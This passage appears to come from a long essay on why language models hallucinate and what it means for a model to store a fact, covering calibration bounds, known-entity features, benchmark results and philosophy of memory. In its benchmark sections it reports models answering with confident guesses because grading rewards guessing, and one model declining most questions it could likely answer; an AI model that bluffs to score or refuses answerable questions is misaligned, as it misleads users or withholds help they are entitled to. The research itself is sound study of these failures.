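The first three accounts explain why the model says "Glasgow" or "Dundee". Failure to abstain explains why the model names a town at all, so this account can combine with any of the other three. Interference and failed access can also occur together, since Merrick's stronger trace may keep the model from recalling Merrin's birthplace.

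Hallucination requires reconstruction only when the model never learned the fact. If it never learned where the Scottish engineer Merrin was born, it has to get "Glasgow" from what it has learned about other Scottish engineers. A retrieval system could make the other errors by selecting the wrong entry, failing to find the right one, or holding a false one. For example, if a website wrongly gives Merrin's birthplace as Perth, a model that says "Perth" may have retrieved exactly what it learned.

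Questions about things that don't exist are clear cases of missing items. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented terms and entities. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, a question that implies it has a meaning, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed. The weights held nothing about these concepts in either case, so the difference must come from how readily each question leads a model to decline.

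### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. One would expect such scattered answers if the date is missing from the weights.

They also proved a lower bound on how often such errors must occur in a base model, meaning a model after pretraining but before post-training. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the data helps to predict. If a base model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, it will give false answers at least about as often as facts appear only once in its training data.

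The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose one in five of the birthdays in a large body of text is the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about one in five of the next birthdays from the same source will belong to people whose birthdays have not appeared before. The model has learned nothing about these birthdays, but it imitates text that contains dates, so it gives a date too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

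If $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, the bound is

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20 million of which are the only mention of their fact. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about

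$$0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - 0 = 0.18 ,$$

so at least 18% of its answers will be false. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in this example, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

The proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. For the birthdays of people absent from the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance and is wrong half the time, so nearly all the dates the model generates for them must be wrong.

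The bound holds for any learning method, including one that stores every training example perfectly. The errors come from facts absent from the training data, and the number of such facts is estimated from those that appear only once. A perfect retrieval system that had to imitate the training text would therefore make these errors too, so the result doesn't favour reconstruction over retrieval. Real models can do worse because they also fail to recall some facts from training, though they can do better when facts are partly predictable, since a guess of "Glasgow" is sometimes right.

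An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered neither prompts nor answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative when the training text is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what those cover and decline everything else. It would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in their sense, because it would decline far more often than the training text does.

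"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes the survival of hallucinations after post-training to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for declining.

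As a remedy, they suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for a wrong answer. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then have an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from the benchmarks.

### Features for familiar names

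A model needs some internal sign of which questions it can answer if it is to decline the right ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

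Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while its counterpart for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features also influence whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and could even decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

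The features affect recall too. Attention heads that extract facts about a subject attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names. A familiar name and an unfamiliar one therefore lead to different processing before the model has produced any answer. (The researchers had to push hard, adding vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, and the effects were weaker in two larger models.)

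Anthropic's researchers reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, features that promote "I can't answer" become active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and known-entity features suppress them. The name "Michael Jordan" activates known-entity features, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked about his sport. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model apologises and declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

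This mechanism can misfire because it responds to the name rather than to the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some known-entity features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. The mechanism is probably only part of the explanation, because these experiments also needed strong interventions, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

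A model would therefore be most likely to hallucinate Ada Merrin's birthplace if she were fairly well known but few texts gave it. Li's knowledge probes suggest that this combination is common. For obscure entities, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% about founding years. For prominent ones, they correctly answered 73% of the name questions but only 47% of the year questions. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. Models also tend to guess founding years, giving wrong answers 37 to 47% of the time, compared with under 1% for capitals.

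A model can also learn something false about a familiar name. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* found that changing the entity features affects this false answer too.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that comes closer to distinguishing true answers from false ones. They took questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered, rightly or wrongly, and looked at its activations just before the answer. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, we can use this feature to tell which is which about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. The activations therefore give some warning of an error before the model makes it, but not enough to catch every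 one.

### How often current models guess

Two models can have the same measured knowledge but hallucinate at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorted models' responses to requests for descriptions of people, places and other entities into correct, hallucinated and declined. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both correct for 38.8% of the entities. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% and Gemma less than 3%. If hallucination were inseparable from recall, models that recall equally well should not differ this much.

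*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software to test what models can recall without search tools and whether they decline to answer when they can't. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

The test's hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. Of the rest, it is the share that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed these rates in June 2026:

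| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2% on an updated version of the test, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the new version calculates the rate in the same way, a model that gets half the questions right would answer about 2% of all questions wrongly at Gemini's rate and 43% at GPT-5.5's. A model can therefore recall many facts and still rarely guess wrongly.

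At present, models that decline more often also tend to give fewer correct answers. On one of the harder levels of Li's test, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined only 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 51%, compared with 73% for the older model. Li thinks most of the difference comes from refusals, not lost knowledge, though nobody can check this from the answers alone. *PhantomBench* found that models which often declined questions about non-existent concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

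### Wrong answers that related models share

Li also compared the wrong answers that different models gave about rare facts. Among questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, versions that appear to share the same weights gave the same wrong answer 30 to 55% of the time. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero. The number of questions per pair was often small. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for example, gave the same wrong answer to eight out of nine.

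If models filled gaps only from general patterns, those trained on much the same text should often give the same answer, such as "Glasgow" for a Scottish engineer's birthplace. On these questions they rarely did, although a founding year has more plausible answers than that birthplace. Something particular to each network must affect which wrong answer it gives.

Interference could produce a shared wrong answer, because it depends on how a network has arranged its items. But the same weights could also repeat an arbitrary guess, since Li set the models to choose the most probable token at each step. A shared wrong answer therefore shows that the weights consistently produce a falsehood, but not that they store it as a fact about the item.

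Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was an exception, sharing 36 to 50% of its wrong answers with each of several other companies' models. Li thinks this may come from training on text that other models had written. If so, one model's guess became part of another's training data, and the second model may now retrieve it.

Direct evidence for interference in large models is limited. Li cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which popular knowledge suppressed less popular knowledge and made hallucinations more common. In the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, most wrong answers were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that a geometric memory might also produce false associations.

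The evidence for failed access is stronger. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking nearly doubled the share of difficult questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in many attempts, although false facts in the thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues that found two sources of error inside models. Sometimes the early MLP layers add too little information about the subject, as expected if the fact is missing. Other times the upper layers fail to extract the right fact, which looks more like failed access.

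### Hallucination or confabulation

"Hallucination" normally means perceiving something that isn't there, and *Just noise in the neurons* objects that language models have no senses that could go wrong. Some people prefer "confabulation", the term neurologists use when patients with memory disorders report false memories without meaning to deceive. This term is better because it describes the error as one of memory. It also suits false statements made from true material, such as Claude's answer about Karpathy, who does work on deep learning.

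Hallucinations most resemble human false memories when they come from interference. Students who falsely recall "chair" and Hopfield networks that settle into a blend of three patterns both produce something that several stored items support. DeepSeek, by contrast, gave a different birthday for Adam Kalai on each of three attempts, and these look like arbitrary guesses.

"Confabulation" is misleading if it suggests damage. A base model that makes up a birthday is continuing text plausibly, as pretraining taught it to do. The word also suggests that nothing in the system registers the error, but Gemma's activations carry some warning. *knowledge and memory* (2025) contrasts a programmer, who can tell that they never learned a certain Ruby command, with a model that invents a command. Known-entity features give a model a crude version of the programmer's ability, though they are better at detecting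 unfamiliar names than missing facts.

The word also doesn't fit a model that repeats a false claim from its training text, such as the website's claim about Perth, because the model didn't make the claim up.

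## Is the distinction well defined for compressed, distributed memory?

To say that a model retrieved one false answer and made up another is to assume that these are different things, even in a network that keeps thousands of items in the same weights. We can test that assumption on a much simpler memory, the curve

$$y = x^2 - 2x + 3 .$$

The curve $y = x^2 - 2x + 3$ passes through the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 6). Suppose someone wants to remember these points and writes down only the three coefficients, 1, −2 and 3. All three points can be recovered from the formula. For example, putting in $x = 3$ gives $9 - 6 + 3 = 6$. But no coefficient belongs to any one point, and the 6 isn't written down anywhere. If the second point had been (2, 4), all three coefficients would have been different, because the curve through the points would have been the straight line $y = 2x$. The formula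 also gives 11 at $x = 4$, although nobody stored a fourth point.

We can still work out where each answer comes from. For each point, we can take the quadratic curve that matches the original curve there and is zero at the other two points. These three curves add up to the original.

| Due to the point | $x^2$ | $x$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| (2, 3) | −3 | 12 | −9 |
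| (3, 6) | 3 | −9 | 6 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | 3 |

At $x = 2$, the three parts give 0, 3 and 0. The answer comes entirely from the second point, so this is retrieval by all four marks, even though every coefficient is shared. At $x = 4$, the parts give 2, −9 and 18, which add up to 11. This answer depends on all three points and on the assumption that the curve is quadratic, so it is a reconstruction.

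This analysis requires knowing which points the person wanted to remember. The same curve also passes through (0, 3), (4, 11) and (5, 18), and someone who wanted to remember those would have written down the same coefficients. That person would retrieve the 11 and reconstruct the 6. We can't tell from the coefficients alone which of the two people wrote them.

### Compressed files and Bloom filters

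Compressed files share storage too. A ZIP program replaces a repeated phrase with an instruction to copy it from earlier in the file. In a list of gigs, the second "at the Boardwalk, Manchester" might become "go back 60 characters and copy 28". Damage to the first mention then also corrupts the second, but an undamaged file unpacks to exactly the original list.

A JPEG file stores less information than the original picture. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, which reduces many of the smallest amounts to zero. Viewing software rebuilds the picture by combining the same patterns in the rounded amounts stored in the file. The result is specific to that picture, but the original's finest detail cannot be recovered from the file.

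A Bloom filter, which programs use to check quickly whether an item has been added to a set, stores even less. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a name, the program uses fixed formulas to turn the name into a few positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To check a name, it looks at the bits in that name's positions. If they are all 1, the program has probably added the name before, but if any of them is 0, it never has.

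Suppose the Boardwalk sets positions 2 and 7, and another Manchester club, the Haçienda, sets positions 4 and 7. If the Cavern Club's positions are 2 and 4, the filter gives a false "yes" for it because the two real entries have already set both positions. With 10 bits per stored name and seven positions per name, the filter wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of new names, however long the names are. But it can't list the names it has received, much as some models can recognise an answer they can't produce.

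If two other clubs had already set positions 2 and 7, adding the Boardwalk would have changed nothing in the filter. The filter would then give the right answer about the Boardwalk even though it held no trace of the Boardwalk being added.

So shared storage is compatible with exact retrieval, partial retrieval and no individual trace. There are still four arguments that the distinction fails for networks, based on how they store or produce things.

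### No copy, so no retrieval

Elan Barenholtz holds that language has no stored meanings, and he applies the same idea to memory. His laboratory profile, *Elan Barenholtz*, describes memory as a product of "sequential generation rather than storage and retrieval". The introduction to his article *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* states that an LLM "stores no facts".

*Memory Isn't Real* defends the same view in more detail. The essay's main example is a model that recites the American Pledge of Allegiance one token at a time. According to the essay, the model does not retrieve the Pledge, because its weights contain no representation of the Pledge as a whole, only parameters that reliably produce each next word from the words before it.

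The first premise is true if it means that the weights contain no string of text. The coefficients of the curve don't contain a 6 either. The argument also needs a second premise, that a system can retrieve only what it holds as a copy, and this is too strong. A ZIP file would fail the test whenever it replaced a phrase with an instruction to copy. If the parameters reliably produce the Pledge, and do so because of what training on the Pledge did to them, then they hold information that is specific to it and that fixes the output. (Producing it one token at a time makes no difference, as with the recitation of a novel.)

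The essay partly accepts this by calling the Pledge a special case. It says that past examples leave traces in the weights which steer generation "without dictating a single predetermined path". That is right for most of what models write. When a model drafts an email, it has no finished email to retrieve. But for the Pledge, the weights do practically dictate a single path. The essay's claim that the particulars of any single sentence are soon lost is also too general, because some models retain a lot of exact wording.

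The essay also points out that people can picture their mother doing a cartwheel into a ball pit as easily as they can picture her smile, and takes this as a sign that they never retrieved anything in the first place. But the curve gives 11 at $x = 4$ as easily as it gives 6 at $x = 3$, and someone still had to supply the 6. The ability to produce new things doesn't show that the old ones weren't stored, because a memory that stores the smile and combines it with other things would have the same ability.

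The essay also appeals to simplicity, arguing that because language models produce coherent speech without a separate record for every sentence, we shouldn't assume that the brain keeps such records. This argument has a similar gap. It is a fair point against separate records, but much weaker evidence against item-specific information in shared connections, which language models turn out to have.

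The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis" and argues that it generates by formula, as human culture largely does. A formula that many texts share is not specific to any of them, so a model that fills one in may retrieve the formula and reconstruct the particular text.

### Which experience left the trace?

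Philosophers of memory have a more careful objection, which begins with the causal theory of remembering. The classic version of that theory comes from a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) recounts that before then, many philosophers believed an account of remembering didn't need to mention causes.

Besides the lasting trace described at the start, Martin and Deutscher required the person to have observed the event and to represent it now accurately enough. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan retells the case Martin and Deutscher used to show why the trace matters. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident then wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells him all about the first accident, and Kent later forgets that Gray told him.

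Kent can now describe the first accident correctly, and the accident even caused this ability, through Gray. But he has relearned what happened rather than remembered it, because no state that formed in him during the accident survived to contribute to his description.

Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that we can't draw this distinction for a memory that blends experiences. Suppose someone drinks wine at a birthday party in a restaurant. In the kind of network Robins considers, this strengthens the links between "party", "birthday", "restaurant" and "wine". Later the person drinks wine at a gallery opening and has a work dinner at a restaurant, which changes some of the same links. If the person then correctly recalls wine at the party, we can't tell which occasions contributed to the answer. Robins concludes that philosophers can't accept both the causal theory and distributed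 traces of this kind, but doesn't say that they should give up the distributed traces.

Applied to language models, the objection would rest on two claims that both need qualifying. The first is that retrieval needs a trace of a particular training example, and the second is that a network that blends its examples has no such traces.

Blending doesn't always remove an item's separate contribution. The table for the curve lists what each point contributed, although only the totals are kept. Similarly, each pair in a linear associator trained by Hebb's rule makes a separate contribution to the summed weights. Robins's example shows that one can't determine an item's history from the finished network, but that history may still have made a difference.

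In a deep network, the contributions of training examples don't simply add up, because each example's effect depends on what the network has already learned. McClelland and Rumelhart define a trace as the weight changes that an experience causes. This definition still applies when an example arrives, but later training can cancel or amplify those changes. Even so, we can ask what the network would have answered if it had been trained without that example.

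Sometimes storing an item makes little or no difference to the memory. The Boardwalk left no trace in the Bloom filter when other clubs had already set its bits. Similarly, a network that already predicts a sentence almost perfectly barely changes when it is trained on it again. Robins's objection therefore holds for only some items in a blended memory.

Requiring a trace of one particular example also suits events better than facts. Kent remembers *that* accident only if his memory comes from it, but knowledge of where Oasis first played doesn't have to come from any particular article. If 200 web pages name the Boardwalk, what matters is whether the model would still give that answer had all of them been left out of its training data. If further training erased the fact and then taught it again, the model would know it just as well as before.

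Other philosophers have tried to keep the causal theory for events as well. Sutton and O'Brien, in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, argue that distributed traces can have content and are compatible with the causal theory. *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory*, a dissertation, uses "trace" to mean the kind of causal connection that remembering involves, rather than a stored image. Robins had considered the related idea that a trace is a disposition to form a representation. She worried that if the disposition consists only of connection strengths, later experiences will wear it away like any other pattern.

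A more radical response drops the causal requirement. De Brigard (2025) calls this position simulationism in *Simulationism and Memory Traces*. In Kourken Michaelian's version, remembering is imagining an episode from one's own past using a system that does so reliably. Kent may then count as remembering after all, which Michaelian has come to accept.

Langland-Hassan agrees with Robins that many experiences may shape one trace, but keeps the causal theory by locating the connection to the event outside the trace. He compares traces to stage props. A theatre can use the same kitchen set for every scene in a kitchen, so the audience needs something other than the set to know which evening the scene takes place.

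Langland-Hassan's main example comes from his own cooking. He made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and can picture the process easily, but no longer remembers the first time. If each occasion had left its own recording, it is hard to see why making oatmeal again should make the first time inaccessible. Langland-Hassan suggests that he remembers the paneer by combining a general picture of his kitchen, which may come from hundreds of evenings, with the belief that he has made the dish only once. That belief comes from the evening he made it. When he makes a dish a second time, he loses the belief and therefore the memory of a particular occasion.

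Memories of recent events may be connected to those events in a different way. A man in the lift who wonders whether he locked his door has locked it hundreds of times, so he already has the mental images he needs. But if he has just locked it, those images come to mind more easily for a while, and he can treat that ease as evidence that he did. Langland-Hassan presents both mechanisms as plausible, not established.

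The first one has a difficulty. If the brain stores beliefs in shared connections too, then the belief "I have made this only once" faces the same objection as the original memory. Langland-Hassan replies that such a belief is about a single event, so other experiences will rarely help to produce it. This seems reasonable, but an ordinary trace with unusual content could stay separate for the same reason.

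For networks, the most useful part of the proposal is that recall can use material that isn't specific to the item. General weights can supply what a Manchester club is like, while a small amount of information about Oasis determines which club it is. The model by Spens and Burgess combines general and specific information in a similar way.

### One multiplication, two readings

Another objection comes from Beckmann's point, mentioned earlier, that any multiplication by a weight matrix can count as recalling stored vectors or as combining inputs. Take the invented scores from the earlier example of additive recall, with one row for "Oasis" and one for "first gig". The columns stand for Manchester, the Boardwalk and the Cavern Club. If both inputs have an activation of 1, the layer computes

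$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can work this out one column at a time. The score for the Boardwalk is $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 4$, so the layer combines two pieces of evidence into one output. Or we can work it out one row at a time:

$$1 \times (3,\ 2,\ 0) + 1 \times (0,\ 2,\ 3) = (3,\ 4,\ 3) .$$

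On the second reading, each input calls up a stored list of scores, and the layer adds the lists. Beckmann calls the first reading "feature combination" and the second "feature recall". Both readings always apply, but combination seems more natural when an image network detects a circle from several edges, and recall seems more natural when the circle then activates the digits that usually contain one (0, 6, 8 and 9). One option Beckmann considers is to accept that the choice between them is only a matter of what we find useful.

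A database look-up can also be described as a combination of many stored entries, so this description doesn't make the distinction between retrieval and reconstruction meaningless. Suppose a table has one row for each of three bands, and each row stores that band's club. Representing the first band as $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and multiplying by the table returns the first row, which is an ordinary look-up. Each entry in the result is also a weighted sum of the entries for all three bands, with a weight of zero for two of them. The table stores the first band's club under either description. Retrieval and reconstruction differ in where the content of the answer came from.

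Beckmann also considers a way to separate combination from recall by measurement. For an output $k$, let $w_{ik}$ be the weight from input $i$. The connectivity ratio is

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|} .$$

The ratio is close to 1 when a single input accounts for nearly all the weight, which suggests recall, and low when many inputs contribute, which suggests combination. In the example, Manchester and the Cavern Club each have a ratio of 1, while the Boardwalk has $2/4 = 0.5$, the lowest possible with two inputs. So the measure would classify the two wrong answers as recalled and the right one as combined.

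That may be right, since the layer does use both inputs to favour the Boardwalk. But it shows that the ratio measures how many inputs shape an output, not whether the weights hold something specific to the item. A single strong link could equally encode a general rule. Beckmann's notion of recall deliberately includes the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried", as well as false links.

The ratio also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose we record the activation of "Oasis" as 10 instead of 1 and divide its weights by 10. Every output stays the same, but the Boardwalk's ratio rises from 0.5 to $2/2.2$, or about 0.91. Beckmann suggests a variant that multiplies each weight by the input's actual activation. This would solve the problem, because the two inputs would contribute 2 each whatever the units, but the ratio would then describe one particular use of the layer rather than the layer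 in general.

Then there is the question of what counts as an input. In the linear associator with two non-overlapping keys, the weight matrix was

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -1.4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If we treat each unit as a feature, both outputs have a ratio of $1.4/1.6$, or about 0.88. If we treat each band's key as an input feature and each club's pattern as an output feature, the ratio is exactly 1, because each key produces one club's pattern and none of the other's. Beckmann sensibly says that researchers should first break activations down into meaningful features, since single units rarely correspond to one. The result will then depend partly on how they find the features.

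Beckmann reports no measurements. He proposes checking whether outputs with high ratios match recognisable cases of retrieval, and whether the ratios in a trained model fall into two separate clusters. Two clusters would be good evidence that trained networks produce outputs in two different ways, but would not show which outputs depend on item-specific information.

### If every decoder generates

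The last objection is that all recall involves producing something. A disk drive turns magnetic patterns into electrical signals, a program turns those into characters, and a screen draws the letters of "the Boardwalk" anew each time. If reading from a database is also generation, then calling a language model's recall generative doesn't distinguish it from retrieval.

Every read-out is a process, but processes differ in how much of the content they add. The same ZIP program unpacks a list of gigs and a tax return, so the differences between the two results must come from the files. A different decoder could supply nearly all of the content itself. For example, a program could contain the whole text of a novel and print it when it receives a file consisting of a single 1.

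The distinction is harder to draw for neural networks, because the same weights both store facts and decode them. A weight that helps to produce "the Boardwalk" may also help to produce English grammar. Researchers can separate the two jobs in special cases. Ravfogel and colleagues gave a small network new facts by replacing only its subject embeddings, so the embeddings stored the facts and the MLP decoded them. Nobody has found a comparable division in a large language model between the weights that store facts and the weights that decode them.

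But we can ask how much the network holds about an item without finding the line, by comparing it with a network that has the same general knowledge but lacks the item. Morris and colleagues define unintended memorization this way, and the comparison works the same wherever the information is stored. If every decoder generates, we have to ask how much of its output comes from information about the item, which can be anywhere from none to all of it.

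### Retrieval by degrees

The natural proposal is to treat retrieval as a matter of degree. To see what this could mean, suppose we also want to remember a fourth point, (4, 15), but still have only three coefficients. No quadratic passes through all four points. The quadratic with the smallest total squared error is $y = 2x^2 - 5.8x + 6$, which gives 2.2, 2.4, 6.6 and 14.8 instead of 2, 3, 6 and 15.

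Every answer is now slightly wrong, because each is a blend of the stored values. If we raise the stored value at $x = 2$ by 1 and fit the curve again, the curve's value there rises by only 0.55. This number is called the point's leverage. It is also 0.55 at $x = 3$, and 0.95 at each end. The leverages in this kind of fit always add up to the number of coefficients, which is 3 for a quadratic. With 300 points, the average leverage would therefore be 0.01, and a typical answer would depend almost entirely on other points.

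Leverage measures one of three quantities that matter here. The other two are the amount of item-specific information behind an answer and the influence of the cue.

| | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific information | Count the bits that the model saves compared with a reference model that lacks the item | The choice of reference model |
| Dependence on training examples | Train again without the examples and compare the answers | Copies of the same fact elsewhere in the data |
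| Influence of the cue | Reword the cue, and give it to a model that lacks the item | Cues that both select an item and describe it |

In the earlier example, naming the Boardwalk as the venue of Oasis's first gig was worth about 10 bits, but only 3 to someone who already knew that the band started out in Manchester. The item-specific share of the answer is therefore 100% by the first comparison and 30% by the second. Neither is wrong, because the first counts everything about Oasis as specific to the item and the second counts only the venue of the first gig. We have to state which item we mean before we can measure the share.

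For the second, retraining a large model for every fact would be far too expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect with influence functions, which calculate how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Shalizi's first example of retrieval involves a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* and comes from Grosse and colleagues, who used this method in 2023. But influence isn't the same as retrieval. On the original curve through three points, raising the stored 6 by 1 raises the retrieved answer at $x = 3$ by 1 and the reconstructed answer at $x = 4$ by 3.

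The first two measures can also give different results when a fact is common. If 200 pages name the Boardwalk, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model holds all 10 bits. Removing all 200 would be a better test, but it would also require finding every paraphrase. Conversely, a model may infer that Anna works in Leeds from a single page about her employer's office locations. Removing that page would change the answer, even though the page doesn't mention Anna.

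The cue is the hardest of the three to measure, because it can select which text a model recalls and can also provide information about the answer. If we change the opening words of a novel to those of another novel, a model may recite something completely different, even though the cue provides almost none of the text that follows. By contrast, "Astrid Lindgren was born in" provides a good deal of information about the answer "Sweden", because the name looks Swedish. We can separate these cases by giving the same cue to a model that wasn't trained on the item. Such a model could still guess "Sweden", but it couldn't continue the novel.

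So we can't place every answer, let alone every network, on a single scale from pure reconstruction to pure retrieval. But for a given item, cue and reference model, each of the three quantities has a definite meaning, and a large difference between two answers is real. The same coefficients of the curve produce retrieval at $x = 2$ and reconstruction at $x = 4$, so the question has to be about individual answers rather than whole systems.

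The measures would still disagree in one way even if we could calculate them all perfectly. The people who stored different points and wrote down the same curve have memories that will always behave identically. If we use the same reference for both, the memories hold the same amount of information about $x = 4$ and respond to cues in the same way, but only one of the people was told that the value there is 11. This difference doesn't matter for predicting what a model will answer, but determining whether the model took its answer from a particular text requires the training data as well as the weights.

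## What it can mean to say that a fact is stored

Researchers use very different kinds of evidence to say that a language model "stores" a fact such as the venue of Oasis's first gig. Some measure how much the weights help to specify the venue, some change the weights and look at the answer, and many ask the model. These methods test different claims, and one claim can be true of a model when another is false.

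### Five claims about the Boardwalk

| Sense | The model stores the fact if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Its weights shorten the description of the answer, compared with a model that has the same general knowledge but lacks the fact | Compare the probabilities that the two models give to "the Boardwalk" |
| Causal | Changing an identifiable part of it changes this answer, however we ask, and little else | Change the part, then ask about the gig, about other bands and about other facts concerning Oasis |
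| Behavioural | It produces the answer in at least one context | Give it the opening of an article about the gig |
| Robust | It answers correctly in every wording and in both directions | Ask in several ways where Oasis first played, and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk |
| Dispositional | It would give the answer if someone asked, even when nobody is asking | Ask a plain question in a new session |

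The weights can contain information about the answer even if the model never gives it. Suppose developers penalise a model for naming the Boardwalk until it gives that club a probability of one in a million, and each of 999 other clubs about one in 1,000. The model will now name another club, but anyone who can read all 1,000 probabilities can identify the Boardwalk because its probability is abnormally low. The weights therefore supply about 10 bits, although the comparison in the table would show no saving. A saving is evidence that the weights contain information, but the lack of one doesn't prove that they contain none.

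Whether the causal claim holds depends on what counts as a part. In the curve $y = x^2 - 2x + 3$, changing any single coefficient alters the values at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$. Adding −1, 4 and −3 to the three coefficients together raises the value at $x = 2$ from 3 to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged. If such a combination counts as a part, the curve stores the point at $x = 2$ in the causal sense. In a model with billions of weights, however, someone can probably find a combination that changes almost any one answer and leaves a chosen list of others unchanged. The claim is therefore informative only if researchers identify the part from the way the model normally produces the answer, rather than by searching for any change that works.

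Calderon and colleagues use "encoded" for a version of the behavioural sense and "known" for a version of the robust sense. A model that answers in every context must answer in at least one, so robust storage implies behavioural storage. Calderon and colleagues test for encoded and known facts with different prompts, so exceptions are possible, but fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking and not encoded.

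Neither sense implies the informational one. A model that has learned only that Oasis rehearsed in the club's basement might guess the venue of their first gig however the question is worded, and might guess "Oasis" when given the club. But it has no more information about the gig than a reference model that has also learned about the rehearsals.

The dispositional claim is about what the model is ready to do, even when it isn't recalling the fact. A glass is fragile while it sits in a cupboard, and a model can be ready to name the Boardwalk while it is processing a recipe. A model that needs 100 words of an article before it names the club passes the behavioural test but lacks this readiness. A model that answers the plain question but can't name the band when given the club has the readiness but fails the robust test. If developers instruct a model to decline all questions about music,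 its readiness may remain but never show, just as a glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile but doesn't break.

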